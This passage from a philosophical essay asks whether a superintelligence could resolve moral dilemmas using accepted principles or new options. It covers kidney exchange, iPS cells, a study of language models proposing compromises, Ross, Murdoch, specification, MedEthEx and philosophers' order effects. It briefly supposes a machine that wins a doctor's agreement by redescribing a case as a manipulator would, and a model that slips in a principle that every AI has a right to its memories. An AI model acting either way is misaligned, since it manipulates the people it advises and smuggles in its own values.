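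Abraham and colleagues let the people who run an exchange add further instructions, such as to weight each transplant by the years of life it is likely to add, or to give an acutely ill teenager a kidney if at all possible. Such instructions would often break a tie, but they can also change which matching is best when there is no tie. Suppose one matching saves three patients who would gain 12 years each, and another saves two who would gain 25 years each. The first saves more patients, but the second adds more years of life, 50 rather than 36. The program can find the best matching under either instruction, but somebody has to choose the instruction, and that is the sort of moral choice the utilitarian and Kantian doctors disagreed about.

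Still, far fewer people depend on that choice than before kidney exchanges existed, when every patient with a badly matched donor had to wait for someone else's kidney.

### Arranging the world to avoid conflicts

The swap that saves A, B and C was available to the hospitals before anyone noticed it. In other cases, nobody can meet both requirements until somebody builds or invents something.

Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel (2011), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, argue that people have a duty to find options that nobody had listed. The term "moral overload" comes from the economist Timur Kuran. *What Do We Have to Lose?*, a paper on technologies that take over moral work, explains it as having more obligations than one has the resources to meet. Its example is Jaap, who believes he ought to attend a protest in the United States but can't afford the flight. Engineers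 constantly face this problem. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *2.1 Dilemma of Moral Overload* gives the examples of wanting to protect privacy while preventing terrorism, and to make the world more sustainable while creating jobs.

People usually respond to a moral dilemma by deciding which value matters more and giving up some of the other for it. Van den Hoven and colleagues point out that a dilemma depends on a situation that prevents people from meeting all their obligations, so another response is to change the situation. Their argument starts from the moral remainder, such as what the doctor still owes Samir after treating Nora. They think it supports a principle that people should reshape the world so that they can meet all their obligations. This principle is second-order because it is about people's other obligations. Technical innovation is one way to follow it.

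Airport body scanners are a good example. Early models in the United States showed security officers an image of the traveller's naked body, and people argued about how much privacy to give up for safety. Engineers then wrote software that displays a generic body outline and marks where something may be hidden, so officers know where to search without seeing the traveller's body.

The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus had proposed a similar rule in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), that we should arrange our lives and institutions to minimize moral conflicts. According to PhilArchive's abstract, she held that dilemmas are real even though moral principles can be consistent, meaning that people could obey all of them in some possible world. Following her rule would in effect bring our world closer to that one.

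The rule directs attention to decisions that people make long before a dilemma arises. If a hospital often has two patients who need the same drug, but its manager orders only one dose at a time, the manager has done more to cause the conflict than anyone on the night shift. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* makes this point about governments, some of which had cut their healthcare budgets, making doctors and ministers more likely to face such choices in a pandemic. A superintelligence might help most at this stage, because forecasting that a ward will run short next month and ordering more is easier than finding a second dose at night.

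Neither version of the rule can be absolute. A person who makes no promises and has no friends will have very few moral conflicts, but hardly anyone thinks that is a good way to live. Preventing conflicts also costs money, so the duty to prevent them can clash with other duties. For example, a hospital that keeps a spare dose of every rare drug may have to do without a nurse.

New options can also create obligations. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) give the example of two friends who hold parties on the same evening. Before cars, a guest had to choose between them. With a car, the guest can attend both but loses a good excuse for missing one. Similarly, once couriers can bring a drug across the city at night, a hospital that lets Samir die because it lacks a dose bears a responsibility it didn't have before.

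### Stem cells without embryos

The dispute over embryonic stem cells is a harder test of the idea that invention can relieve moral conflict, because the two sides disagreed about a basic moral question. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, which makes them valuable for studying diseases and perhaps for replacing damaged tissue. To obtain them, scientists usually destroy a human embryo a few days old. Some people believe that such an embryo has the same right to life as a child, and others believe that it is a cluster of cells with no interests. More facts were unlikely to settle the dispute, since the two sides could agree on all the biology and still disagree about the embryo's rights.

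In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, at Kyoto University, added four genes to mouse skin cells and turned them into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell, much as embryonic stem cells can. The following year Yamanaka's team and a group in Wisconsin led by James Thomson did the same with human cells. Scientists could now make human cells with this ability without destroying an embryo.

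For much of the research, this ended the conflict. People who think embryos have a right to life and people who think they don't could both support work on the new cells without changing their minds. The solution therefore passes the test for needing no new theory. It came from biology, and a machine brilliant at biology with no views about embryos could have found it. But ethics may have prompted the search. Yamanaka has said that looking at an embryo through a microscope made him think of his daughters and want to find another way.

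The invention only partly resolved the dilemma, though. Scientists kept using embryonic cells, partly as a standard of comparison for the new ones, and researchers who want to know how human embryos develop still have reason to study embryos. The invention also didn't settle whether an embryo has a right to life. Fertility clinics still have to decide what to do with the embryos their patients don't use, and people disagree about that as sharply as ever.

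It also raised questions that nobody had needed to ask before 2006. In 2012 researchers in Kyoto used reprogrammed mouse cells to make eggs that developed into live pups. If this becomes possible in humans, a skin sample might be enough to make someone a parent, and lawmakers would have to decide what kind of consent that requires. The new cells also complicated the argument that embryos deserve protection because they could become people. If a skin cell could become a person too, with enough help from a laboratory, does it deserve protection? Defenders of the argument have what seems a reasonable reply, that an embryo develops by itself in the right surroundings, whereas scientists have to turn a skin cell into something else first.

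Danaher and Sætra describe a similar history with mechanical ventilators. Ventilators could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, so doctors could preserve organs they would previously have lost. Doctors then had to ask whether it was acceptable to keep someone alive for that purpose. Most ethicists decided it was, preferably with prior consent, and the debate led to a new definition of death.

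### Can language models propose better options?

Most moral conflicts lack the precise goal and precise list of possible moves that kidney exchange has, so finding a new option means finding an idea that can be put into words. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such ideas.

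They assembled 307 dilemmas, each with two options. They adapted 156 of them from film plots and 151 from an existing collection of situations that AI systems might face at work. To each they added two more options:

- A **compromise** keeps at least one central aim from each of the original options and states a rule for trading them off.
- A **reframed alternative** changes the structure of the conflict by bringing in a new moral principle, a person or group that the original options left out, or a different time frame or institution.

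People with graduate training wrote the extra options for 164 of the dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers discarded the unsuitable ones. Five people and 15 language models then judged each dilemma. Separate groups of people judged the two-option and four-option versions, so the comparison doesn't show anyone changing their mind.

Given four options, people chose one of the new ones about 61 per cent of the time, and compromises were more popular than reframed alternatives. But in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, people and models mostly chose one of the two original options.

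Choi and colleagues had another language model label the values that each option served. In the film-based dilemmas, the extra options shifted people's choices towards "wisdom" by 5.8 percentage points and GPT-5's by 8.4. This doesn't tell us much, because the label covers sound judgment and careful thought about consequences, which almost any sensible compromise involves. "Freedom" fell by 7.1 points for GPT-5 but by less than one point for people, so the model seems to have been more willing to accept a compromise that left somebody with less say.

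The models agreed with people in roughly 67 per cent of cases where people had chosen a new option and roughly 50 per cent of cases where they had chosen an original one. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models share a sense of when a balanced answer is best, but it may be a weak sign. The models picked new options about 60 per cent of the time overall, so a model that picked them at that rate without reading the dilemma would agree with people in 60 per cent of the first group of cases and 40 per cent of the second. The actual figures are only 7 to 10 points higher.

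On average, the models chose the new options 41 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had. People chose them 60 and 62 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap was about as wide for models from other companies as for GPT-5 itself. People and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap, and Choi and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. But people judging the same dilemmas chose both sets of options at nearly the same rate, which makes it less likely that GPT-5's options were simply twice as good. Until someone has people and models write options for the same dilemmas, it would be unwise to treat one language model's check of another's moral proposals as a second opinion.

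The researchers also compared proposals directly. People, GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 all wrote options for the same dilemmas, and 61 online evaluators said which of two proposals was better. The figures are the percentage of these comparisons that each author won:

| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise: overall | 29.3 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
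| Compromise: balance between the two sides | 29.3 | 64.7 | 54.2 | 51.8 |
| Compromise: feasibility | 33.3 | 49.8 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Reframed: overall | 23.7 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Reframed: quality of the reframing | 21.0 | 68.8 | 51.3 | 58.8 |
| Reframed: moral acceptability | 27.5 | 65.5 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Reframed: feasibility | 43.0 | 43.8 | 59.3 | 33.8 |

All three models easily beat the human writers overall. They did so again when trained evaluators scored the proposals against checklists, including ethical checklists designed by philosophy specialists. Their lead shrank on feasibility, which matters because a proposal that nobody can carry out doesn't help the doctor. GPT-5 was best at reframing a conflict, but its reframed options were hardly more feasible than the human ones, and Qwen's were less feasible.

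The human writers also had a target of at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left them about eight minutes to think of two new options for each and write them in English, a second language for many of them. The online evaluators were native speakers and may have given higher ratings to fluent writing. The result shows that models can outdo educated people who are working quickly, but not how they would compare with an experienced mediator or a nurse who knows the ward.

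Choi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The dilemmas are all in English, and there were few participants. The main instructions asked the models to consider whether an option was feasible and helped to resolve the conflict. This may have favoured the new options, and every model the researchers retested with neutral instructions chose them less often. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the scores measure only how good they seemed as written.

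### Proposals that need a new principle

A high score in this study doesn't mean that a proposal solves a dilemma with principles people already accept. Choi and colleagues say they didn't set out to solve dilemmas in the strict sense, and their instructions called for options that reduce a conflict. A compromise may meet each requirement only in part, and its trade-off rule sets how much of one value to give up for another. That rule may contain a weight that nobody has agreed to, as when a machine valued a promise at twelve percentage points.

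Reframed alternatives raise a different problem, because one way to qualify is to introduce a new moral principle, meaning one absent from both original options. Such a principle may already be familiar. Suppose a nurse has to choose between telling a frightened patient the truth and sparing him distress, and a model suggests asking him how much he wants to know. This introduces the principle of respecting the patient's wishes, which nearly everyone accepts, so the proposal passes the test for needing no new theory. Now suppose a company has to choose between deleting an AI system's records to protect customers and keeping them to investigate a fault, and a model proposes moving them to a sealed archive because every AI system has a right to its memories. That principle is also absent from the original options, but most people have never accepted it.

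The evaluators' checklist gave points for a principle missing from the original options. GPT-5 scored 91 out of 100 on this item, while people scored 66.5. The score doesn't separate cases like the nurse's from cases like the company's. Finding out how often models solve dilemmas without a new ethical theory would require running the test on each proposal.

### Does a new option solve the dilemma or replace it?

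One might object that all these solutions replace the dilemma with an easier question. The original question was which of two patients should get the only dose, and finding a second dose leaves that unanswered.

This is right about many thought experiments. In one well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the case to ask whether it is right to cause one death to prevent five. If a superintelligence replies that the bystander should pull the emergency brake, it has missed the point, because the story has no brake. The options in a thought experiment are fixed, so a superintelligence cannot find more by searching.

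Even here, an extra option can affect how people see the original two. Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who gave people a version of the trolley case in which the bystander could also stop the trolley by sacrificing himself. People who had considered that option were much less willing to divert the trolley in the standard version. Perhaps they thought they shouldn't impose on a stranger a sacrifice they wouldn't make themselves. If so, the third option helped them notice a reason that already applied to the first two, although they still had to decide how much weight to give it.

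In real life, the list of options may be incomplete. If there was a second dose in the cupboard, the doctor only seemed to face a dilemma, and finding the dose solves it.

Invention is different, and here the objection has some force. A scientist in 2000 who had to choose between destroying embryos and giving up a promising line of research could not have used a technique discovered in 2006. If her conflict was genuine, Yamanaka's later work doesn't change that or show what she should have done. It spared later scientists the same choice.

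In some real situations, a person's options are nearly as fixed as those in a thought experiment because somebody enforces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case of Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp. A guard tells her to choose which of her two children will live, and says both will die if she refuses. The case is fictional, but people have faced choices like it. A superintelligence advising Sophie could look for a bribe, a lie or a distraction, but it might well find nothing with a reasonable chance of working.

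The doctor has more opportunity to find other options than Sophie does, and she can keep looking for a second dose for Samir after giving the first to Nora.

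## Reading the situation and applying accepted principles to it

Suppose the doctor asked Nora yesterday whether she had any other way to get the drug. Nora said no, and the doctor promised her the only dose. Nothing else sets the two patients apart, so the doctor is about to keep her promise.

The doctor's own notes contain enough for her to see that this would be a mistake. One line records that Nora's brother runs a pharmacy. Another, from a different shift, records that he phoned to offer Nora a dose of the drug and that she told him not to bother. The doctor read both lines but never connected them. A machine that connected them would advise her to give the hospital's dose to Samir and send for the brother's, and both patients would live. Nora's concealment hardly affects this verdict, because most people would break even an honestly obtained promise to save a life. It mainly affects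 how much the doctor should apologize to Nora.

Now suppose the brother sold his dose this morning, so both patients will die without the one on the ward. The doctor could read this situation in at least three ways:

- She gave her word and Nora is relying on it, so Nora should get the dose.
- Nora got the promise by hiding the very thing the doctor asked about, so it doesn't bind. The patients are level again and the doctor should toss a coin.
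- There would have been two doses if Nora had told the truth. Samir shouldn't die because of her lie, so he should get the dose.

All three readings use familiar principles. A doctor who had thought only of the first might change her mind on hearing the second, without learning a new fact or adopting a new theory. Ethical theories leave a lot of room for this kind of improvement. Beauchamp (2003) complains in *The Nature of Applied Ethics* that philosophers have stated their theories so generally that it is usually unclear how to apply them to a controversial case.

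### Ross on duty and perception

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, argues that several features, rather than one, make acts right. He lists seven prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, give people what they deserve, do good, avoid doing harm, and improve oneself. The duty to keep promises supports treating Nora. The duty to do good supports treating either patient, and the duty to give people what they deserve may support treating Samir.

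Ross thought that anyone who reflects on these duties can see that they are real, much as people can see that an axiom of arithmetic is true. But he did not think anyone could see in the same way which duty is stronger in a particular case. He offered no formula for deciding this, and cited Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. He added that such judgments can be wrong even after the fullest reflection.

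Perception here means noticing every morally relevant feature of a situation and judging what they amount to together. Greater cognitive power would clearly help with noticing. A tired doctor may overlook the brother's phone call, or forget it while she thinks about Samir's daughter in the corridor. It is less clear that greater cognitive power would help with judging. If Ross is right, a machine that judged the promise to be stronger than Samir's claim could list the features it had noticed but couldn't derive the verdict from them, so the doctor would have to see for herself that the verdict was right or trust the machine.

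### Murdoch's mother-in-law

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch describes a mother-in-law who reaches a new moral view just by looking again. The woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She always behaves beautifully towards his wife, but finds her good-hearted but unpolished, undignified and tiresomely juvenile. Murdoch supposes that the wife has moved abroad or died, so that nothing outward changes. The mother-in-law then reflects that she herself is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous. She looks again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as simple rather than vulgar, spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than juvenile.

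She changed her mind about whether "vulgar" or "spontaneous" is the right word, without learning any new facts or adopting a new principle. She still thinks that vulgarity is a fault and spontaneity is a charm. Words like these describe and judge a person at the same time.

The doctor's notes may contain such a word. If she has described Nora as manipulative, she will probably think the lie cancels the promise. She may be less sure if she remembers that another hospital once promised Nora a drug and then ran out of it, because Nora may then seem to her a frightened woman who wanted one certain dose and one in reserve. A machine could recheck such descriptions more often than any doctor has time to, and test each against all the other information it had about the patient.

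Murdoch admits that an observer might say the mother-in-law is deluding herself because she wants to think well of her son's wife. A second look isn't always more accurate than the first. Murdoch also thinks that seeing someone justly takes a kind of loving attention, and if she is right, cognitive power may not be enough.

### Particularism

Ross held that a promise always counts for something, even when another duty outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies this. He holds that a feature which is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. Borrowing a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. But if the borrower learns that her friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks she has no reason at all to return it to him. On this view, Nora's lie may leave the promise with no force,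 and there may be no general principle for when a lie does this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out a natural objection to particularism. Good judges can work out whether an action is right from its ordinary features. The objection is that to do this, they must have at least implicit knowledge of regularities that connect those features with rightness, and moral principles state such regularities. Particularists can reply that people do many things reliably without relying on a finite set of rules, such as telling when a joke would be out of place.

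Particularism makes a superintelligence's verdicts harder to check, although its claim that good judges don't need a theory of any kind might seem to suit a machine that solves dilemmas without a new one. If the verdict about Nora doesn't follow from any principle, it is itself a basic moral premise that the doctor hasn't yet accepted, so it fails the test for needing no new theory. A particularist machine could win the doctor's agreement only by describing the case until she saw it the same way. Murdoch's mother-in-law changed her own view by redescribing what she saw, but a skilled manipulator could use the same method to change the doctor's.

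### Specification, from start to finish

Henry Richardson proposed specification, a method with more explicit steps, in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990). When two principles conflict, he suggests making one more exact by adding a clause about when, how or to whom it applies.

The doctor could start with a rule to keep her promises to patients and a rule to give patients with equal needs an equal chance. The first requires her to treat Nora, and the second requires a coin toss. She could then make the first rule more specific, so that it requires her to keep a promise to a patient unless the patient got it by hiding something she had asked about.

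She then checks that the new rule covers nothing the original did not, as a genuine specification requires. Hers passes, because anyone who keeps an honestly obtained promise is keeping a promise. Richardson uses the same check to reject a rule, from a well-known textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, that doctors must follow a patient's written instructions whenever they are clear and relevant. Beauchamp and Childress present this rule as a specification of respect for the patient's autonomy. But a patient may change his mind without changing the document, and a doctor who followed the document would then not be respecting his autonomy.

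Next she checks that the added clause is connected to the original rule. People keep promises so that others can rely on their word, and a rule that protected promises obtained by lying would give people a reason to lie. Last, she checks that the new rule fits her other beliefs. Richardson's standard here is coherence, meaning that the revised principles should support one another. If she already thinks a landlord may cancel a lease a tenant got with forged references, the new rule fits well.

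The rule about keeping promises doesn't apply to Nora, so only the rule about equal chances is left, and the doctor tosses a coin. Because the two principles no longer conflict, she doesn't have to decide how much a promise matters.

*Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) objects that the weighing still happens but is now hidden. Somebody had to decide that Nora's lie mattered more than her reliance on the doctor's word, and the finished rule doesn't record how close that decision was. The next doctor to use the rule will treat a terrified patient's half-truth like a calculated fraud. The paper favors stating the competing considerations openly and arguing about which matters most in each case, so that people can see where they disagree.

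### When a specification becomes a new principle

Richardson's own medical example is much harder than Nora's. The parents of a severely malformed newborn ask the hospital to stop feeding the child. The staff accept that they should not kill, should respect parents' reasonable choices, and should benefit their patients. Richardson considers a narrower rule against killing, which protects people who have attained self-consciousness, and also those who could develop it and would not be better off dead. Under this rule, directly killing a human being who meets neither condition is not generally wrong.

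The rule narrows the original, since it forbids fewer killings. But many people who accept the rule against killing have never thought that it depends on self-consciousness, and some would be appalled by the idea. For them the clause is a new basic premise. The narrowing check can't detect this because it only tests whether the new rule covers fewer actions, and "keep your promises to patients whose names begin with S" would pass it too. The doctor's clause added no new theory because she derived it from the point of promising, which she already accepted. Unless the hospital staff can derive the clause about self-consciousness from something they already believe, it is new theory, even if it is presented as a clarification.

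The newborn rule also leaves much undecided. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* reports that Carson Strong, a critic of Richardson, applied Richardson's rules to a more detailed case. The patient was a girl with a chromosomal disorder, serious heart defects and a gullet that didn't reach her stomach. She had a 10 per cent chance of surviving her first year. The rules gave no clear answer, because they didn't settle whether she would be better off dead or whether she had a right to surgery.

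Strong preferred to compare her case with two clearer ones, one in which doctors should operate and one in which they may stop treatment, and to follow whichever was closer. He thought her case was closer to the second. But judging which is closer requires deciding whether a small chance of survival matters more than the degree of mental disability, so the comparison depends on the same weighing.

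### A program that learned a rule from ethicists

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), two computer scientists and a philosopher, tried to get a machine to find such a rule. They first wrote a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It multiplied rough scores for each person's pleasure by rough probabilities, added up the results and chose the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was easy, but most ethicists reject a theory that could permit killing one person to save five. The team then turned to Ross's approach, which fits people's judgments better but has no procedure for ranking duties when they conflict.

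Their next program, MedEthEx, deals with cases in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the doctor has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction) for each of three duties: to prevent harm, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like irrational fear. It scores +1 if the decision is less than fully autonomous. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy.

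With three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, there are 18 possible cases. The team gave the program the right answer to four of them, relying on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and on their own ethicist. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order:

| The refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's religious beliefs forbid an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
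| A patient believes false rumours about a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| A man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is cured, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| A man who seems depressed refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

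MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Each case supplied a correct example, in which the right option was preferable to the other, and an incorrect example, in which the preference was reversed. The program subtracted the second option's scores from the first's and looked for the minimum differences that would make the first preferable. It found four sets of minimums, and an option is preferable if it meets any one set. The simplest requires only that the option score at least three points higher on autonomy, as accepting a refusal does whenever the refusal is fully autonomous.

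Under this rule, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. Otherwise she should accept the refusal. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, report that the rule also gives the correct answer in the other 14 cases. They believe the rule was implicit in what ethicists already thought but that nobody had stated it before.

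This is a modest discovery. Half of the 18 cases involve a fully autonomous refusal, and Anderson and colleagues explain the answer to the antibiotic case by saying that a doctor must respect any such decision by a competent adult. That principle settles nine cases before the program starts. The program added a line dividing the other nine, seven of which call for another try. Still, a line that experts follow but cannot state is useful to a junior doctor, and a more powerful machine might find similar lines in conflicts with thirty considerations instead of three.

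### Who sets the weights

The programmers didn't assign weights to the three duties, and no fixed weights would have worked. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the value of one point of harm prevented, benefit and autonomy. In the cancer case, trying again scores higher only if *n* + *b* is greater than *a*. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores higher only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*n* + *b*), which requires *a* to be greater than *n* + *b* and so contradicts the first condition. The ethicists were in effect giving a fully autonomous refusal priority over everything else, which is why the team wanted a method that could express more than a weighted sum.

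But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal had scored +10 instead of +2, ordinary weights could have reproduced all 18 answers. People chose the scale, the list of duties and the answers to the four cases. They also scored each patient, so somebody had already judged that the religious man's refusal was fully autonomous and the depressed man's was not. Such judgments are the perception that Ross and Murdoch were writing about, and MedEthEx made none of them. Language models can now read a description of a patient and propose such scores, though how well they do this has to be tested.

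Other people would have made different choices. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that nobody can specify or balance the principles of medical ethics without an account of what is good for people. A score for "quality of life", for example, assumes such an account. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* suggests that an artificial agent may eventually need only one duty, to produce enough expected welfare. A machine that started from that duty could give the man with the antibiotic a very different answer.

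The four training cases don't determine the rule either. Under a rival rule, the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the levels of harm and lost benefit add up to at least two. This rule also gives the right answer in all four cases. It differs from the learned rule in only one of the 18 cases, where a patient refuses for a bad reason and would suffer slight harm but lose no other benefit. An example might be someone who turns down an ointment for a mild rash because of a rumour. The doctor should try again under the learned rule but accept the refusal under the rival. More computing power won't show which rule is right. Someone has to judge the ointment case or give a further reason to prefer one of the rules.

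Anderson and colleagues accept that their method can learn only where ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson add that machines probably shouldn't act where ethicists disagree, and that laying out the features of a contested case might resolve the disagreement or show exactly what it is about. That hope seems reasonable, but the method extends existing agreement to similar cases, and ethicists are divided on most of the dilemmas that people want a superintelligence to solve.

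Anderson and Anderson also describe what should happen when ethicists give different answers to two cases with identical scores. Either the scale is too coarse or the cases differ in a way nobody has recorded, so the machine should prompt them for a finer scale, a new feature or a new duty. This would work well for the doctor. A promise to an honest patient and the promise to Nora look the same until someone adds a column for deception, which everyone already knew could matter. But if the ethicists had judged two patients differently because one was rude, the same procedure would prompt them for a moral distinction to justify the difference.

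### Reflective equilibrium

Defenders of these methods can answer that a weight or an added clause need not be arbitrary. They can appeal to John Rawls, who clearly influenced Richardson and whose idea of reflective equilibrium inspired the Andersons. On this idea, a person starts with the judgments about cases that she is surest of and with principles that seem to explain them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they all fit. If the doctor's judgments about landlords, sick notes and lifeboats all make better sense once she accepts that lying can void a promise, then they support the clause, even if she had never put it into words.

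Rawls compared this with the study of language, and *In Defense of a Linguistic Model for Reflective Equilibrium in Ethics* (Proveot, 1990) defends the analogy. English speakers know that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule it breaks. A linguist who writes the rule down hasn't changed the language. Similarly, even if nobody had stated the rule that MedEthEx learned, it need not be a new theory, because the ethicists were already following it.

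One objection to the analogy with language is that it fits badly with the idea that ethics is objective. If all competent speakers use a word in a certain way, that usage is correct. But a slaveholder in a slaveholding society could have made his principles and judgments highly consistent and still have been wrong about slavery. Rawls's method allows for this to some extent, since the slaveholder could have revised his judgments after considering arguments and facts from outside his circle. How far he would have revised them depends on which judgments he was prepared to give up.

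The same difficulty affects the three readings of Nora's case. Each can become a specified rule, and each fits judgments that many people share. Those who would keep the promise can point out that doctors treat drunk drivers and patients who lie about their drug use as well as they treat anyone else. The coin toss fits what most people think about promises obtained by fraud. Those who would treat Samir can point out that if a man on a sinking ship throws away a spare life jacket and then claims the last one, most people would give it to someone else.

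A superintelligence could test each rule against thousands of the doctor's other judgments, which no human philosopher has the time or memory to do. It might find that one of the rules contradicts things she is sure of, which would be real progress and need no new theory. It might also find that she could keep any of the three rules by giving up a few judgments, different ones for each rule. Counting the judgments she gives up wouldn't settle which rule to keep, because she may care more about one judgment about drunk drivers than about five about life jackets. If she can say which judgments she would rather give up, that settles it, at least for her. Her colleague might give up different ones and arrive at a different rule, with principles that fit together just as well.

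The machine's own rules would need this kind of correction too. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, observe that much work on machine ethics assumes people can test a system in conditions close to those it will work in, and can supervise it as they improve it step by step. MedEthEx had 18 possible cases, and ethicists could check every one. A superintelligence would soon face cases that no ethicist had judged or imagined, and a rule that matched human judgment in every earlier case could still give the wrong answer in the next.

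## Whether more capable reasoners judge dilemmas better

A superintelligence could compare a rule about promises with thousands of the doctor's other judgments, so we might expect it to judge her case better. If greater ability does improve moral judgment, we should already see signs of this among people and among language models, since both vary a good deal in how well they reason. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied both, with mixed results, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a better judgment.

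### Measuring judgment without an answer key

Nobody has an answer key for whether to treat Nora or Samir, so an examiner can't test judgments about their case the way one can test a medical student on drug doses, where pharmacologists know the right answers.

Some researchers use ordinary people's verdicts as the answer key. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that a system which perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would not be good at maths, and would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. A machine that predicts what most doctors would do about Nora has the same problem. It would also lose marks for noticing something all the doctors had missed, which is what people hope a superintelligence would do.

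Other studies don't need an answer key because they measure something other than correctness, and the simplest such measure is consistency. If a doctor tosses a coin between two equally sick patients on Monday but treats the younger of two on Tuesday, her choices seem inconsistent unless she can give a reason for the difference. But consistency doesn't show that a doctor's judgments are good, since one who always treated the taller patient would also be consistent.

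Researchers can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the doctor reads the charts, and see whether her verdict changes. If it does, at least one of her verdicts is wrong, unless the options are tied. The test can expose a mistake without anyone knowing the right answer. But it can't show that an unchanged verdict is correct, and somebody has to decide which details don't matter. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) is about language models, but the claim in its title is also true of doctors.

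A third approach is to grade the reasoning. Experts list the considerations that a good answer should cover, and a grader checks for them. A reasoner could cover them all and still weigh them badly. Finally, researchers can ask readers which advice they prefer. This shows how convincing readers find the advice, but they may be wrong about the dilemma.

### Philosophers and the order of the questions

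Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. The order shifted the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups'. If training in moral reasoning made people's judgments more reliable, an irrelevant detail like order should have affected the philosophers less.

The order of the dilemmas also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. For example, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order, and 46 per cent after the other. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

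In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for effects of expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the agent's action in two versions of the trolley problem, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Switch, the agent diverts a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other version was either Push, in which he shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which he uses a lever to drop the hiker into its path through a trapdoor.

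People who saw Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral. People who saw it second gave it 4.2, on the bad side. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. Philosophers were no less affected by the order than the other academics, although the study was large enough to detect even a small advantage for philosophers.

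The participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, and another had a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. A similar case involved a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79 per cent of those who read about deaths chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent of those who read about lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

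Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or among those who said their opinions were already stable. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first, and 56 per cent when it came second. That shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

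Some of these results have more charitable readings. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second case people saw. Instead, people's choices in the second case moved towards an even split.

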